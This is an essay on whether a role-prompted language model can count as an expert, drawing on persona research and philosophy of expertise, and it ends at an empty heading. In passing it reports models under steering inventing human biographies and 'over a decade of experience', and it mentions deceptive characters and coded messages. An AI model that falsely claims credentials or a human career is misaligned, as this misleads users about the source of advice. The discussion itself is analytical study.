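# Whether expertise can be attributed to a role-prompted language model

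## Role prompts, and what could be called the expert

A role prompt, such as "You are a tax lawyer" or "You are a board-certified cardiologist", is an instruction to a language model to answer as a certain kind of person. Users type role prompts into chatbots, and companies include them in the hidden instructions behind their products. The answers usually sound like a professional's, with the profession's vocabulary and habits of organisation, and sometimes a remark about "my practice". It is less clear whether anything here should be called an "expert", and if so, which part. Philosophers' accounts of expertise, testimony and authority bear on this question, as do experiments in which computer scientists have measured what role prompts change.

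### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this probability as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), where w₁…wₙ is the context, all the text so far. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on the context and on the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained network.

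In pre-training, the first stage of training, a network predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and an optimiser adjusts its weights to reduce the error. To predict well, the network must learn more than phrasing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a network needs some working version of multiplication. By the same reasoning, a network that continues pharmacology textbooks well must carry a good deal of pharmacology in its weights, and also a good deal about how cardiologists, worried patients and sellers of supplements write, since each would continue a text differently.

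A network at this stage is called a base model. It continues documents and has no particular tendency to help anyone. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers lay out text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, then adjust the weights so that the Assistant's turns become more helpful and accurate, using example conversations, human ratings of answers and written specifications of good conduct. Researchers disagree about how much new ability this adds. Marks and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic describe a common view among developers that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pre-training. They cite evidence on both sides. One group found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to learn to solve them from scratch.

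### What a role prompt changes

A role prompt usually sits in a message that a product's operator places before the user's question. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* calls this the developer message, which takes priority over the user's instructions, and suggests opening it with a section headed "Identity". The network processes this message as more context. If q is the question, r the role prompt, a the answer and θ the weights, then adding the role changes the distribution from which the model draws its answer from P_θ(a | q) to P_θ(a | r, q), without changing θ.

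Fine-tuning would change the model's parameters, θ. Pasting an entry from a drug database into the prompt would leave θ unchanged but supply the missing facts. The prompt "You are a board-certified cardiologist" neither changes θ nor supplies any pharmacology. It can still change which answer is likely, because cardiologists' texts differ from other people's in content as well as style. A role might therefore, in principle, raise accuracy without adding knowledge, by making the better parts of what the network already encodes more likely to appear in its answers, but it might also lower accuracy.

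Suppose a woman who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, is prescribed the antibiotic clarithromycin and asks a chatbot whether she can take both. She should not, because clarithromycin blocks the liver enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, and the buildup in her blood can destroy muscle and injure the kidneys. Doctors usually pause the simvastatin or choose another antibiotic. She could ask the same model three times: with no role, after "You are a board-certified cardiologist", and after "You are a layperson with no special training in this subject". The layperson prompt comes from the experiments on roles in *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). Suppose also that the model, with the same weights each time, gives a plain warning and advises her to call the pharmacist when it has no role, names the enzyme and says "I would hold the simvastatin" as a cardiologist,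 and says that the combination is probably fine as a layperson.

Developers have encouraged people to give language models expert roles. Google listed "Assign a role" among its best practices for prompts and offered a template with a slot for a persona such as an "automotive expert". A later version of the page kept the template but dropped the item from the list. In older documentation, Anthropic said the right role could turn its model Claude into "your virtual domain expert", and listed "Enhanced accuracy" as the first benefit. The documentation compared two analyses of a software licence by Claude. The analysis produced without a role described the agreement as standard. The one produced with the role of General Counsel of a Fortune 500 company identified serious risks in the same clauses and recommended against signing. But the second prompt also stated that the software was for the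 company's core data infrastructure and included a request for a professional opinion, so the role may not account for the whole difference.

The newer advice is more modest. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". OpenAI's early guide suggested "You are an expert …", as The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance* reported, and a sample prompt that begins "You are a world class web developer" survives in its general documentation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for a more recent model, has advice on tone and audience and none on expert roles. (Basil and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from such roles.)

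### Three meanings and three bearers

Someone who calls the cardiologist's answer "expert" may mean that it comes from competence, a stable ability to answer questions or do tasks correctly in a domain, including new ones. This implies that the same source would also answer correctly in other cases. For example, if the antibiotic were azithromycin, which barely affects the enzyme, instead of clarithromycin, the advice should change. If the source still repeats the warning about simvastatin, it has only memorised a sentence.

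Or the speaker may mean only the register, which is the vocabulary, structure, tone and self-description typical of people in a profession. "I would hold the simvastatin" is in the register of a cardiologist whether or not it is good advice.

The word "expert" can also describe a source's relation to a particular listener. An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed in a domain than a given person that the person has reason to defer to it. The same chatbot could be an authority for a patient but not for her pharmacist.

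Among people, competence is easily separated from sounding like an expert. A pharmacist who mumbles may be competent but sound little like an expert, while an impostor in a white coat sounds like one but has little competence.

The "it" in "it is an expert" could refer to the persona, the underlying model, or the deployed system. The persona is the character that the role prompt describes and the model voices. The underlying model is the trained network, which stays the same whichever persona it voices. The deployed system is the network together with its prompt, its tools and sources, and the organisation that runs it. A patient who uses a hospital's chatbot deals with all of this at once.

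Register belongs most naturally to the persona, because it appears with the role prompt and disappears when someone deletes the prompt. Competence is harder to attribute to the persona. The persona may claim board certification, but no board has examined it, and its correct answers about simvastatin come from the model's weights. One can sensibly measure the model's accuracy under a given persona. The baseline is the model's accuracy on the same questions without a role prompt, and the role effect is its accuracy under the role minus the baseline. Suppose the model correctly answers 90 of 100 drug interaction questions at baseline, 90 as a cardiologist and 70 as a layperson. The role effect would be zero for the cardiologist, whose score would be the model's own, and minus 20 percentage points for the layperson.

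A deployed system can also be competent when the network alone is not. A mediocre model that looks up every pair of drugs in a well-kept interaction database may answer very reliably. Without the database, it would lose that reliability, though the persona may sound exactly as before.

### The role-play account

Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing chatbot behaviour as role-play. A prompt that sets up a dialogue resembles the opening of a script, with a short description of a character. If the network has learned well from its training text, the most plausible continuation is what someone who fitted the description would say. The proposal lets one talk about what the *character* believes or wants without having to attribute beliefs or wants to the network.

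They immediately correct the metaphor. An actor usually studies one character in advance and sticks to it, whereas the model is more like "a performer in improvisational theatre". They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot will name an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not settled on one beforehand. The same is presumably true of the cardiologist's career. If a user asks where she trained and regenerates the reply, the answer may change from Boston to Leeds.

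Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, roughly the network plus the sampling procedure, from the simulacra, the characters it can produce. They write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its simulacra. The simulator therefore limits the expertise any persona can show. A cardiologist persona can't draw on pharmacology that the simulator lacks, while a layperson persona can show much less knowledge than the simulator has. We can't infer from this limit how close the model comes to it when nobody assigns a role, so we can't tell in advance whether an expert role helps.

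Shanahan and colleagues also use this account to distinguish kinds of error. A model whose weights date from before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as champions. It then resembles a person who asserts a falsehood "in good faith", though there is no literal belief. To tell this case from pure invention, they suggest regenerating the answer many times. Invented answers will vary in meaning, while wrong information in the weights will keep coming back. A deceptive character might be just as consistent, so they also recommend asking in different contexts. Asking about simvastatin under three roles is one such test.

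All of this concerns base models. Shanahan and colleagues say that it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the metaphor, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may begin to break down. This is a major reservation, because nearly every chatbot a patient could consult has been post-trained.

### How post-training selects a persona

Marks and colleagues take up the case that Shanahan and colleagues set aside. According to their persona selection model, pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A user who assigns no role is therefore still talking to a character. In the simvastatin case, the answer without a role is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show the network without a persona. The comparison is between three personas, and the underlying model's competence has to be inferred from what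 it can do across them.

They also have a helpful way of interpreting mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. (They add a stranger possibility, that the digits serve some purpose outside the story, such as a coded message.) The same possibilities arise when the layperson persona calls the two drugs a safe combination, and the model's other answers help to choose between them. If the model gives the right warning at baseline, the error probably belongs to the layperson character. If it gets the interaction wrong under every role, it more likely never learned the fact.

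How cleanly character and network separate after post-training remains an open question. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user's* message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude favours and one that it disfavours. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the favoured task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such bias. So the Assistant's preferences had affected text that belonged to the user. This counts against picturing the network as an empty stage, though the finding concerns only preferences and doesn't show whether knowledge or carefulness also carries over between personas.

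In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters. They asked each character 240 questions and averaged the network's internal activity over the answers that were in role. The averages differed most along one direction, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end. When Lu and colleagues shifted the activity of two base models along the same direction towards the Assistant, the models' completions of "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants. The Assistant seems to be built in large part from helpful human professionals, in which case the prompt "You are a cardiologist" would move the model only a short distance from its default character.

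A role prompt often only partly changes how a model describes itself. Lu and colleagues took 50 roles close to the Assistant persona, among them lawyer and researcher, and asked each persona questions such as "Who are you?" The models typically took on the job but still described themselves as language models. Qwen, prompted as an economist and asked where it came from, named the Alibaba laboratory that built it. After the researchers shifted its internal activity away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed "over a decade of experience". The shift gave the model a new biography without teaching it any economics or programming. The experiment shows how easily a model can invent credentials, but it tested self-description and not accuracy, so it cannot establish that the answers on economics would have stayed equally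 good.

The persona can also change during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like talk and discussions of their own nature. The user's latest message predicted well how close a model was to the Assistant. A frightened patient might shift the persona in a way that a calm one would not, though the study included no questions about drugs. Lu and colleagues could also keep two of the models near the Assistant by resetting their activity whenever it fell below a floor along this direction, and this barely lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Which character answers therefore depends partly on the operator, and so is a fact about the deployed system.

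### Four actors

Four human performers help to test where the expertise sits.

An actor with no medical training plays a cardiologist and delivers a scripted warning about taking simvastatin with clarithromycin. He sounds like a cardiologist and the warning is correct, but he couldn't answer a question about azithromycin after the show. The competence belongs to whoever advised the scriptwriter, so if anything here is reliable, it is the production. A weak model that reads out entries from a good database is in much the same position.

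A physician playing a physician would answer the azithromycin question equally well in or out of the role, because the competence is her own and the role only gives her a chance to show it.

Then the same physician plays a fool who insists that the two drugs are safe to take together. Her lines are now worthless as advice, though she is as competent as before. An examiner who graded the performance would learn nothing about her medical competence.

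The last case is an actor with no medical training who improvises the part of a doctor. He has watched a lot of hospital drama and never lacks an answer. He chooses each line because it sounds like something a doctor would say, and some lines are right because some medicine is common knowledge. He will answer a question about azithromycin without hesitating, but he may be wrong.

The model always improvises, because it has no script, but it may still know the subject. Its weights probably encode the pharmacology of an interaction as well documented as this one. If they do, the model under the cardiologist prompt resembles a physician playing a physician, and under the layperson prompt it may resemble a physician playing a fool. For an obscure pair of drugs, the cardiologist prompt may instead produce something like the hospital-drama actor, who lacks the medical knowledge. A human performer's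 medical training stays the same from one question to the next, whereas a model can have the relevant knowledge for one question and lack it for the next, and its register may not change.

The comparison fails in other ways too. The physician can leave the stage, and we can then ask her what she really thinks. If we remove a model's role prompt, the Assistant answers, and that is another role. Shanahan and colleagues call this "role-play all the way down". The physician also has a licence she can lose, whereas with a model only the organisation that runs the system has anything comparable at stake. And an actor knows that he is acting and that the audience knows it, which bears on whether a role-played line is an assertion.

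For judging competence, the most important difference between a role-prompted model and a physician playing a role appears when the role is a fool. The physician has the right answer in mind and withholds it, but a model may not do this. The role prompt is part of the input from which the network computes every token, so a layperson prompt might lead the network to compute the right answer without giving it, or might keep the network from computing it at all. A cardiologist prompt could have the opposite effect and bring out knowledge that the default Assistant leaves unused, which a costume does not do for a doctor. One has to measure whether a prompt does this for a model.

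## What makes someone an expert

Suppose a test shows that a language model prompted to act as a cardiologist is right about nearly every drug interaction. Whether this makes anything an expert depends on how expertise is defined. Philosophers and sociologists have defined it by true belief, usefulness to others, research, reputation, command of a field's language, and understanding, mostly with people in mind. With a language model, one also has to ask whether the persona, the underlying model or the deployed system meets the definition.

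Five cases help to compare the definitions. An encyclopaedia of drug interactions contains more correct statements than any pharmacist could recall. A student who has memorised the answer key to a pharmacology exam gets full marks. Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician, found correct results before any institution recognised him. A famous quack draws large audiences for medical advice that doesn't work. The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any physics himself, and in 2006 he answered technical questions about their field so well that specialists could not tell his answers from a physicist's. Most people would call Ramanujan an expert but not the encyclopaedia, the student or the quack, while Collins is harder to classify.

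### True answers, including answers to new questions

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines a cognitive expert as someone who has more true beliefs about a domain, fewer false ones, or both, than the vast majority of people. The definition does not cover people whose expertise is in performing, such as violinists and billiards players. A cognitive expert must also have a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms, because someone who only avoids a few of a field's many popular errors is not an expert. She must also have the skill to reach true answers to questions that are new to her.

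Grundmann points out a problem with the "or both" in *Experts*, a later chapter with the same short title. Suppose a domain consists of 1,000 questions. A cardiologist has a view on 900 of them and is wrong about 50. A layperson has a view on 20 and is wrong about 10. The cardiologist has five times as many false beliefs, so having fewer false beliefs can't be necessary for expertise. It isn't sufficient either, since a sceptic who answers only five questions, all correctly, has no false beliefs but is no expert. Grundmann instead combines reliability, the share of a person's beliefs that are true, with what Goldman calls power, the ability to answer many questions truly. On his account, an expert at a given time is more competent in this combined sense than most people at that time, and competent enough in absolute terms. Ptolemy then counts as an expert astronomer in his own day, though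 schoolchildren now know that the earth goes round the sun. Franz Gall, who judged personality by the shape of the skull, was never an expert on personality.

A role prompt can increase a model's power while reducing its reliability. Suppose that at baseline a model answers 800 of the 1,000 questions, 760 of them correctly, and refers the user to a pharmacist for the rest. When prompted as a cardiologist, it answers all 1,000 and gets 910 right. Its accuracy on the full set has risen from 76% to 91%, a role effect of 15 points, but the share of its answers that are correct has fallen from 95% to 91%. The role has only made the model answer more often, and whether that brings it closer to expertise depends on how one weighs the 150 extra correct answers against the 50 extra errors.

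Goldman defines expertise in terms of beliefs, and it is doubtful that a language model has any. If it has none, a strict reading of the definition would exclude even a model that never gave a wrong answer, for a reason unrelated to medicine. Someone who only wants to assess the competence behind an answer can replace "has a true belief" with "reliably gives the true answer when asked" and keep the other conditions unchanged.

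On this reading, the encyclopaedia fails because it can't work out anything its editors left out. The student fails when an examiner replaces clarithromycin with azithromycin. Ramanujan passes. The quack is what Goldman calls a reputational expert, someone many people believe to be an expert, whether or not he is. Goldman also has a weaker sense of the word, which could apply to Collins. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether clarithromycin makes simvastatin dangerous, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who knows a great deal about the secondary questions may be an expert in the weak sense even if she is largely wrong about the primary ones. A model trained on a field's literature could qualify in the same way. Grundmann considers this expertise in a different domain, the literature, rather than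 a separate kind of expertise.

The underlying model is the most plausible candidate for meeting Goldman's definition of an expert, at least in domains where it answers new questions well. The persona can say only what the model produces, and it is an expert within a fiction, as Sherlock Holmes is an expert on tobacco ash.

The deployed system may qualify as an expert even when the network alone does not, because Goldman allows an expert to answer a new question by using "some external apparatus or data-banks". A case from Grundmann challenges this. Max can't do any advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, instantly answers whatever Max asks. Max can therefore form true beliefs about almost any mathematical question, but he is still not a mathematician. Grundmann thinks this refutes every definition of expertise in terms of true belief or knowledge, since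 Max comes to know what Andrew tells him.

A chatbot that copies out an entry from a drug interaction database is in much the same position as Max. A pharmacist who consults the same database is not, because she knows what to look up and what to do with the result. Asking questions that can't be answered from a single entry can show which of them a deployed system resembles. For example, the patient might call her antibiotic Biaxin, a brand name for clarithromycin, mention a third drug, or say that she took the last tablet yesterday.

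Grundmann defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about the domain than most people, reasons from it more reliably, and is sufficiently competent as a result. He contrasts her with Jane, who believes whatever she reads in a reliable textbook but can't reason her way to anything further. Most of a cardiologist's knowledge of pharmacology comes from texts that other people wrote, so learning from such texts doesn't by itself make a language model like Jane. Jane is disqualified because she can't reason from what she has read. A tester can check whether a model has the same limitation by putting unfamiliar trial results into the prompt and asking what follows. A role prompt would matter here if it changed the model's reasoning, for example by leading it to consider a patient's kidneys before it answered.

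All these definitions make expertise relative to a domain, but a role prompt usually names a job, which can cover several domains. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva (2022) gives the example of epidemiologists who recommend a lockdown. They are experts on infection, but the recommendation also depends on economic and psychological harms and on how to weigh these against lives saved. Similarly, a cardiologist who tells a woman of 85 to stay on a statin combines pharmacology with a view about what is worth putting up with at her age. A model prompted to act as a cardiologist will present both in the same voice. A good score on drug interactions supports calling the model competent in drug interactions, but competence in the rest of what a cardiologist does would need separate evidence.

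### What an expert can do for others

In 2018 Goldman put more weight on what experts do for other people. He defined an expert in a domain as someone with the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems or carry out tasks in it that they could not manage alone. The expert does this by imparting her distinctive knowledge or skills. Goldman still thought that in factual domains this capacity rests on true beliefs. The philosopher Christian Quast also explains expertise by the service experts provide to clients.

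Grundmann rejects this approach because a brilliant cardiologist may be hopeless at explaining anything to laypeople, a good teacher need not be an expert, and a largely incompetent person can still pass on a few truths. The last objection is weak against Goldman's wording, which requires help with a variety of problems. The inarticulate cardiologist is a more serious difficulty. One could reply that she has the capacity to help and lacks only an interpreter, but that reply makes her an expert because of her knowledge, as the earlier definition does.

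A language model easily fits this account. An encyclopaedia also fits, since it has helped many people solve problems they could not solve alone, though this result is less comfortable. Goldman did not seem to mind such results, as he was willing to call Google an expert, or at least a "meta-expert" that directs people to good sources.

If expertise includes helping laypeople, the wording of an answer matters, and a role prompt changes the wording, possibly for the worse. When the cardiologist persona writes "I would hold the simvastatin", a pharmacist understands that the patient should stop taking it for now, but a patient may well read "hold" as "keep" and go on taking both drugs. The plainer baseline answer would then be more helpful, although the persona's answer contains more pharmacology. Instructing the model to explain things to a frightened patient in everyday words might improve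 this kind of expertise more than giving it a professional title would.

On Michel Croce's research-oriented account, as Grundmann describes it, an expert has the capacity to help their discipline make progress. Grundmann objects that this excludes a scientist who can no longer speak or write after a stroke but still thinks clearly about her subject, as well as wine connoisseurs, who have no science to advance. The ability to contribute may also not be sufficient for expertise, since mathematicians have done a great deal for biology without being biologists. Fileva accepts that it is sufficient but doubts that it is necessary, since someone may understand a subject well enough to teach it at a college but lack the creativity to add to it.

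A model that predicted an unreported drug interaction, which a laboratory then confirmed, would have a claim to expertise on Croce's account. Its answer to the simvastatin patient would not help that claim, because the interaction has been in the textbooks for years. A role prompt could matter only by making discoveries more likely. One problem for this account is that microscopes have also helped biology progress, and nobody calls them experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI is a novel case in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. If they are right, the fact that researchers use a model as a tool doesn't show that it lacks expertise. But something must still distinguish the model from a microscope, and the obvious candidate is Goldman's condition, the ability to answer new questions.

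### Reputation and office

On a purely reputational account, a person is an expert because others regard her as one. Grundmann offers unrecognised geniuses and charlatans as counterexamples. Ramanujan was good at mathematics before professors in Cambridge noticed him, and a charlatan's remedies don't work just because he draws crowds. The account may also be circular, because others must believe something about the person, presumably that she is an expert.

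Reputation is not enough to make someone an expert. If it were, an operator could create an expert by typing "board-certified" into a role prompt, as long as enough users believed the claim.

Other writers give recognition a more limited role. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson 2025) opposes an argument by Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik that someone has expert *authority* only if the public appraises her as an expert, partly because the public has interests at stake. One can accept that authority requires public appraisal without accepting that competence does, since someone unknown to the public could be highly competent and still have no standing to tell others what to do.

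*Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) cites Collins and his fellow sociologist Robert Evans for the view that becoming an expert takes both individual accomplishment and external recognition. The paper doubts that generative AI can be an expert in this sense, because it does not negotiate its claims with an audience, cultivate skills or exercise moral judgment. *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?* points to an institutional obstacle. In an organisation, the distinction between experts and others helps settle who may make a decision and who answers for it. An AI system has no such position of its own, so its outputs remain material for people to interpret.

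These objections are strong against the persona and the underlying model, since neither can be held responsible for its answers. They are weaker against the deployed system, which includes an organisation that can be. If a hospital approved a chatbot for questions about drug interactions and took responsibility for its answers, the approval would cover a particular combination of model, role prompt and database. The hospital would have to test the system again if someone rewrote the prompt.

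### Mastery of a field's language

Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field well enough to contribute to it. Interactional expertise is mastery of the field's language without the ability to do its work, and people acquire it by spending time with practitioners. Collins had interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics, since he could discuss the design of a detector with the people who built it but could not have built one himself.

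Interactional expertise demands more than register, which an actor can pick up in an afternoon. Collins, who had this expertise, could follow a technical question he had not heard before and give a sensible answer. Contributory expertise demands the most of the three.

The usual test for interactional expertise is an imitation game, in which a judge questions someone who has a certain kind of experience and someone who pretends to have it, and tries to tell them apart. In *Expertise revisited I* (2016), Collins and Evans date their first games designed for this purpose to 2004. The games involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, so they should be able to pass as people who see it. But few people without perfect pitch have spent much time among people who discuss having it, so they should fail to pass.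 The early results broadly fitted these expectations, although Collins and Evans now call the design "noisy" and inefficient.

Language models seem well suited to interactional expertise, since a text-only model has only language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which draws on Collins and Evans's work, reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland. In a three-party Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Passing as a Finn is some evidence of cultural fluency, but it doesn't show that the model could pass as a Finnish cardiologist before a jury of cardiologists, which is the test that a model prompted to act as a doctor would need to pass.

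The models that Lu and colleagues studied usually still described themselves as language models when given a professional role. In the imitation game, a cardiologist on the jury would immediately recognise such an answer as a model's, whatever its medical quality. A prompt that made the model claim a human career might greatly improve its chance of passing without improving its grasp of cardiology. Anyone who uses the game to measure a model's interactional expertise should therefore leave out questions about identity. Collins and Evans also hold that interactional expertise comes from immersion in a community's talk and that reading its papers is not enough, because much of what practitioners know, such as whose results to take seriously, rarely gets into print. A model has read far more than Collins but has never spent time among physicists. Whether the volume of text makes up for this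 is an open question for each field.

A model prompted to act as a cardiologist seems unable to have contributory expertise in threading a catheter into an artery. But some professional work consists of judgments in words. When a pharmacist checks a list of prescriptions for dangerous combinations, the result is a statement that two drugs should not be combined and a suggestion of what to do instead. A model that reliably produced such statements would be doing that part of the pharmacist's work. In such tasks, there is little difference between talking about the work and doing it, and what matters is whether the statements are correct.

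### Whether expertise requires understanding

Several philosophers think that an expert must understand the domain, and that giving true answers about it is not enough. Grundmann requires an expert's *objectual understanding* of the domain to be sufficiently good and better than most people's at the time. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the facts in a domain are connected, including what causes and explains what. Fileva adds that an expert must be able to form justified beliefs about the subject without relying entirely on another expert's testimony. A pathologist, for example, must be able to examine tissue for signs of disease herself.

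Understanding would explain why the memorised answer key is worth so little. Someone who understands why clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin can infer that another drug that blocks the same enzyme, such as the antifungal itraconazole, will be dangerous too, and that rosuvastatin, a statin that depends much less on that enzyme, will be less affected. The student can't infer either of these from a list of answers.

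The best-known argument from understanding to a verdict on AI comes from Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*. They were responding to scholars who, impressed by the accuracy of machine-learning systems, wanted to grant such systems expertise and authority over people. Their claim also covers large language models, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from the institute of biomedical ethics in Zurich. They rely on virtue epistemology, a family of theories that treats knowledge as an achievement of the knower's intellectual abilities. One can set out the argument in five steps:

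1. Epistemic expertise in a domain requires a certain relation to understanding.
2. It also requires that the expert manifest certain intellectual abilities.
3. AI systems do not stand in that relation to understanding.
4. AI systems do not manifest those abilities.
5. Therefore AI systems cannot be epistemic experts, however accurate they are.

Steps 1 and 3 would be enough to show that present systems are not experts, and so would steps 2 and 4, so a critic has to refute at least one step in each pair. However, neither pair quite establishes the "cannot" in the conclusion, because a later system might manifest an ability that present systems do not. To reach "cannot", the argument also needs the premise that something about being an AI system rules the ability out.

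Grundmann would reject step 1. He says that Ramanujan lacked understanding, because he grasped the solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them, but that other people should still have deferred to him. The example isn't decisive, because Ramanujan may have had a kind of understanding that he couldn't write down as proofs. He kept producing new and correct formulas, which is hard to imagine without some grasp of how such formulas relate to one another.

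Medicine offers other evidence on step 1. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* cites London's view that not every clinical decision rests on a full causal explanation, and that reliable performance validated across different conditions may sometimes matter more. It also cites the opposing view of Kerasidou and Kerasidou that epistemic authority in medicine rests on scientific method, theoretical understanding and clinical justification as well as on recognising statistical patterns. The aspirin case shows that a doctor can give good advice on one drug without knowing its mechanism, but not that someone could be an expert in pharmacology without understanding any mechanisms.

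Step 3 depends on what understanding is. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart distinguishes objectual understanding from pragmatic understanding, which is roughly being able to do something. If pragmatic understanding is enough, a model that handles itraconazole and rosuvastatin correctly has some understanding of this part of pharmacology. If understanding requires a mental state of grasping, correct answers don't settle whether the model understands.

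A good explanation doesn't prove expertise either. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that people have long taken fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, and warns that this may mislead us when a system can explain something without being competent at it. The cardiologist persona names the enzyme, but that sentence appears in many texts, so the model could repeat it without understanding it. A change in the model's advice when someone changes the drug is better evidence, because models can define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it.

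Steps 2 and 4 depend heavily on what "ability" means. In the thin sense, an ability is a stable disposition to succeed, and a model that reliably answers new questions about drugs has one. Virtue epistemologists usually mean a trait for which the knower deserves credit, such as carefulness or open-mindedness. It is far from obvious that a network has such traits, but it is also unclear why expertise should require them, since a vain and incurious cardiologist who is always right about statins is still an expert on statins. Grundmann explicitly excludes these virtues from the competence that his definitions use.

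Functionalists about expertise take this further, replying that what makes something an expert is what it can do, whatever it is made of, and that people use the word to track reliable success on new problems. Recent writing on AI partially supports this reply. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems count as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" because of their demonstrated reliability and superiority. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, observes that in many situations AI systems can act much like human experts and advisers. Neither claim goes quite as far as the functionalist needs. Majszak and Sartori make the gap explicit when they defend the analogy between AI and experts against a critic, Boisseau. In their view, the analogy aims to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

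Max is the hardest case for the functionalist, because he reliably solves new mathematical problems. The functionalist can answer that this success belongs to Max and Andrew together, since it would end if Andrew stopped answering. A network without tools passes the corresponding test because its weights remain when its sources go offline, whereas a system that only relays a database fails. So the functionalist can exclude Max by asking what his success depends on, without mentioning credit or virtue.

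The two sides disagree about less than it first appears. If understanding affects performance, an examiner can test for it with harder questions about unfamiliar drugs and patients, and a model will pass or fail. Understanding that changes no answer makes no difference to patients, though philosophers may still care about it. Ferrario and colleagues are right that accuracy on a fixed set of predictions doesn't establish expertise. But their conclusion that AI systems can't have expertise at all requires the richer senses of "understanding" and "ability", and they give readers who don't already accept virtue epistemology little reason to adopt those senses.

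Domains without agreed answers are harder for the functionalist. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno, in *Large language models in medical ethics*, discuss a study in which GPT-4 identified and articulated complex issues in medical ethics cases. They still advise against attributing expertise to such models, and recommend using them to search records and literature and to teach students. One can count errors in pharmacology, but competent people disagree about what would count as an error in a dispute over whether to continue treatment. "Reliable success" therefore has no clear meaning in such disputes, which leaves the functionalist with less to offer in place of understanding as a criterion for expertise.

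Ferrario and colleagues do allow for expertise that involves AI. They draw on Croce's work on the virtues of groups and on distributed cognition, the theory that a single cognitive process can extend over several people and tools. They argue that a person who successfully appropriates an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. On IBME's account, the AI system alone can have at most weak authority in certain contexts. A good example of a hybrid agent would be a pharmacist who uses a model to search for drug interactions, notices when its answers are implausible and checks the doubtful ones. Together, the pharmacist and the model may catch combinations that either would miss alone. A patient who reads out what the cardiologist persona wrote has not appropriated the system in this sense and is closer to Max.

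On this proposal, the pharmacist's judgment supplies what the model lacks, so the role prompt contributes little. It might even hinder her if the confident professional voice made her less inclined to check the model's answers. If a hospital's pharmacists review a chatbot's answers and correct its database, the whole system could also count as a hybrid expert because it includes people who understand the subject, even though the patient sees only the persona.

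### Which accounts leave room for a model

The table takes "model" to mean the underlying model unless it says otherwise.

| Account of expertise | Could it admit a model? | Does the role prompt itself count? |
|---|---|---|
| Many truths and skill with new questions (Goldman, 2001) | Yes, domain by domain, if reliable answers can stand in for beliefs | No, only a resulting change in correct answers |
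| Evidence and good reasoning from it (Grundmann) | Yes, if it draws sound conclusions from unfamiliar evidence | No, only a resulting change in reasoning |
| Capacity to help laypeople (Goldman's later account, Quast) | Yes, and a deployed system most easily | Yes, because wording affects how much a layperson can use |
| Capacity to advance research (Croce) | Yes, if it can produce new results | No |
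| Reputation alone | Yes, if enough people regard it as an expert | Yes, because the claimed title can create the reputation |
| Accomplishment with institutional standing | Not alone; perhaps a deployed system whose operator answers for it | Slightly, as part of what the institution approves |
| Interactional expertise (Collins and Evans) | Perhaps, if text can replace immersion in a community | It can help a model to pass the test without adding expertise |
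| Contributory expertise (Collins and Evans) | Yes, where the work consists of judgments in words | No, only a resulting change in the work |
| Understanding and intellectual abilities (Ferrario and colleagues) | No, but a person together with an AI system can qualify | No |
| Understanding in the pragmatic sense | Yes, if its answers change correctly when the case changes | No, only a resulting change in those answers |

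## Whether an expert role adds competence

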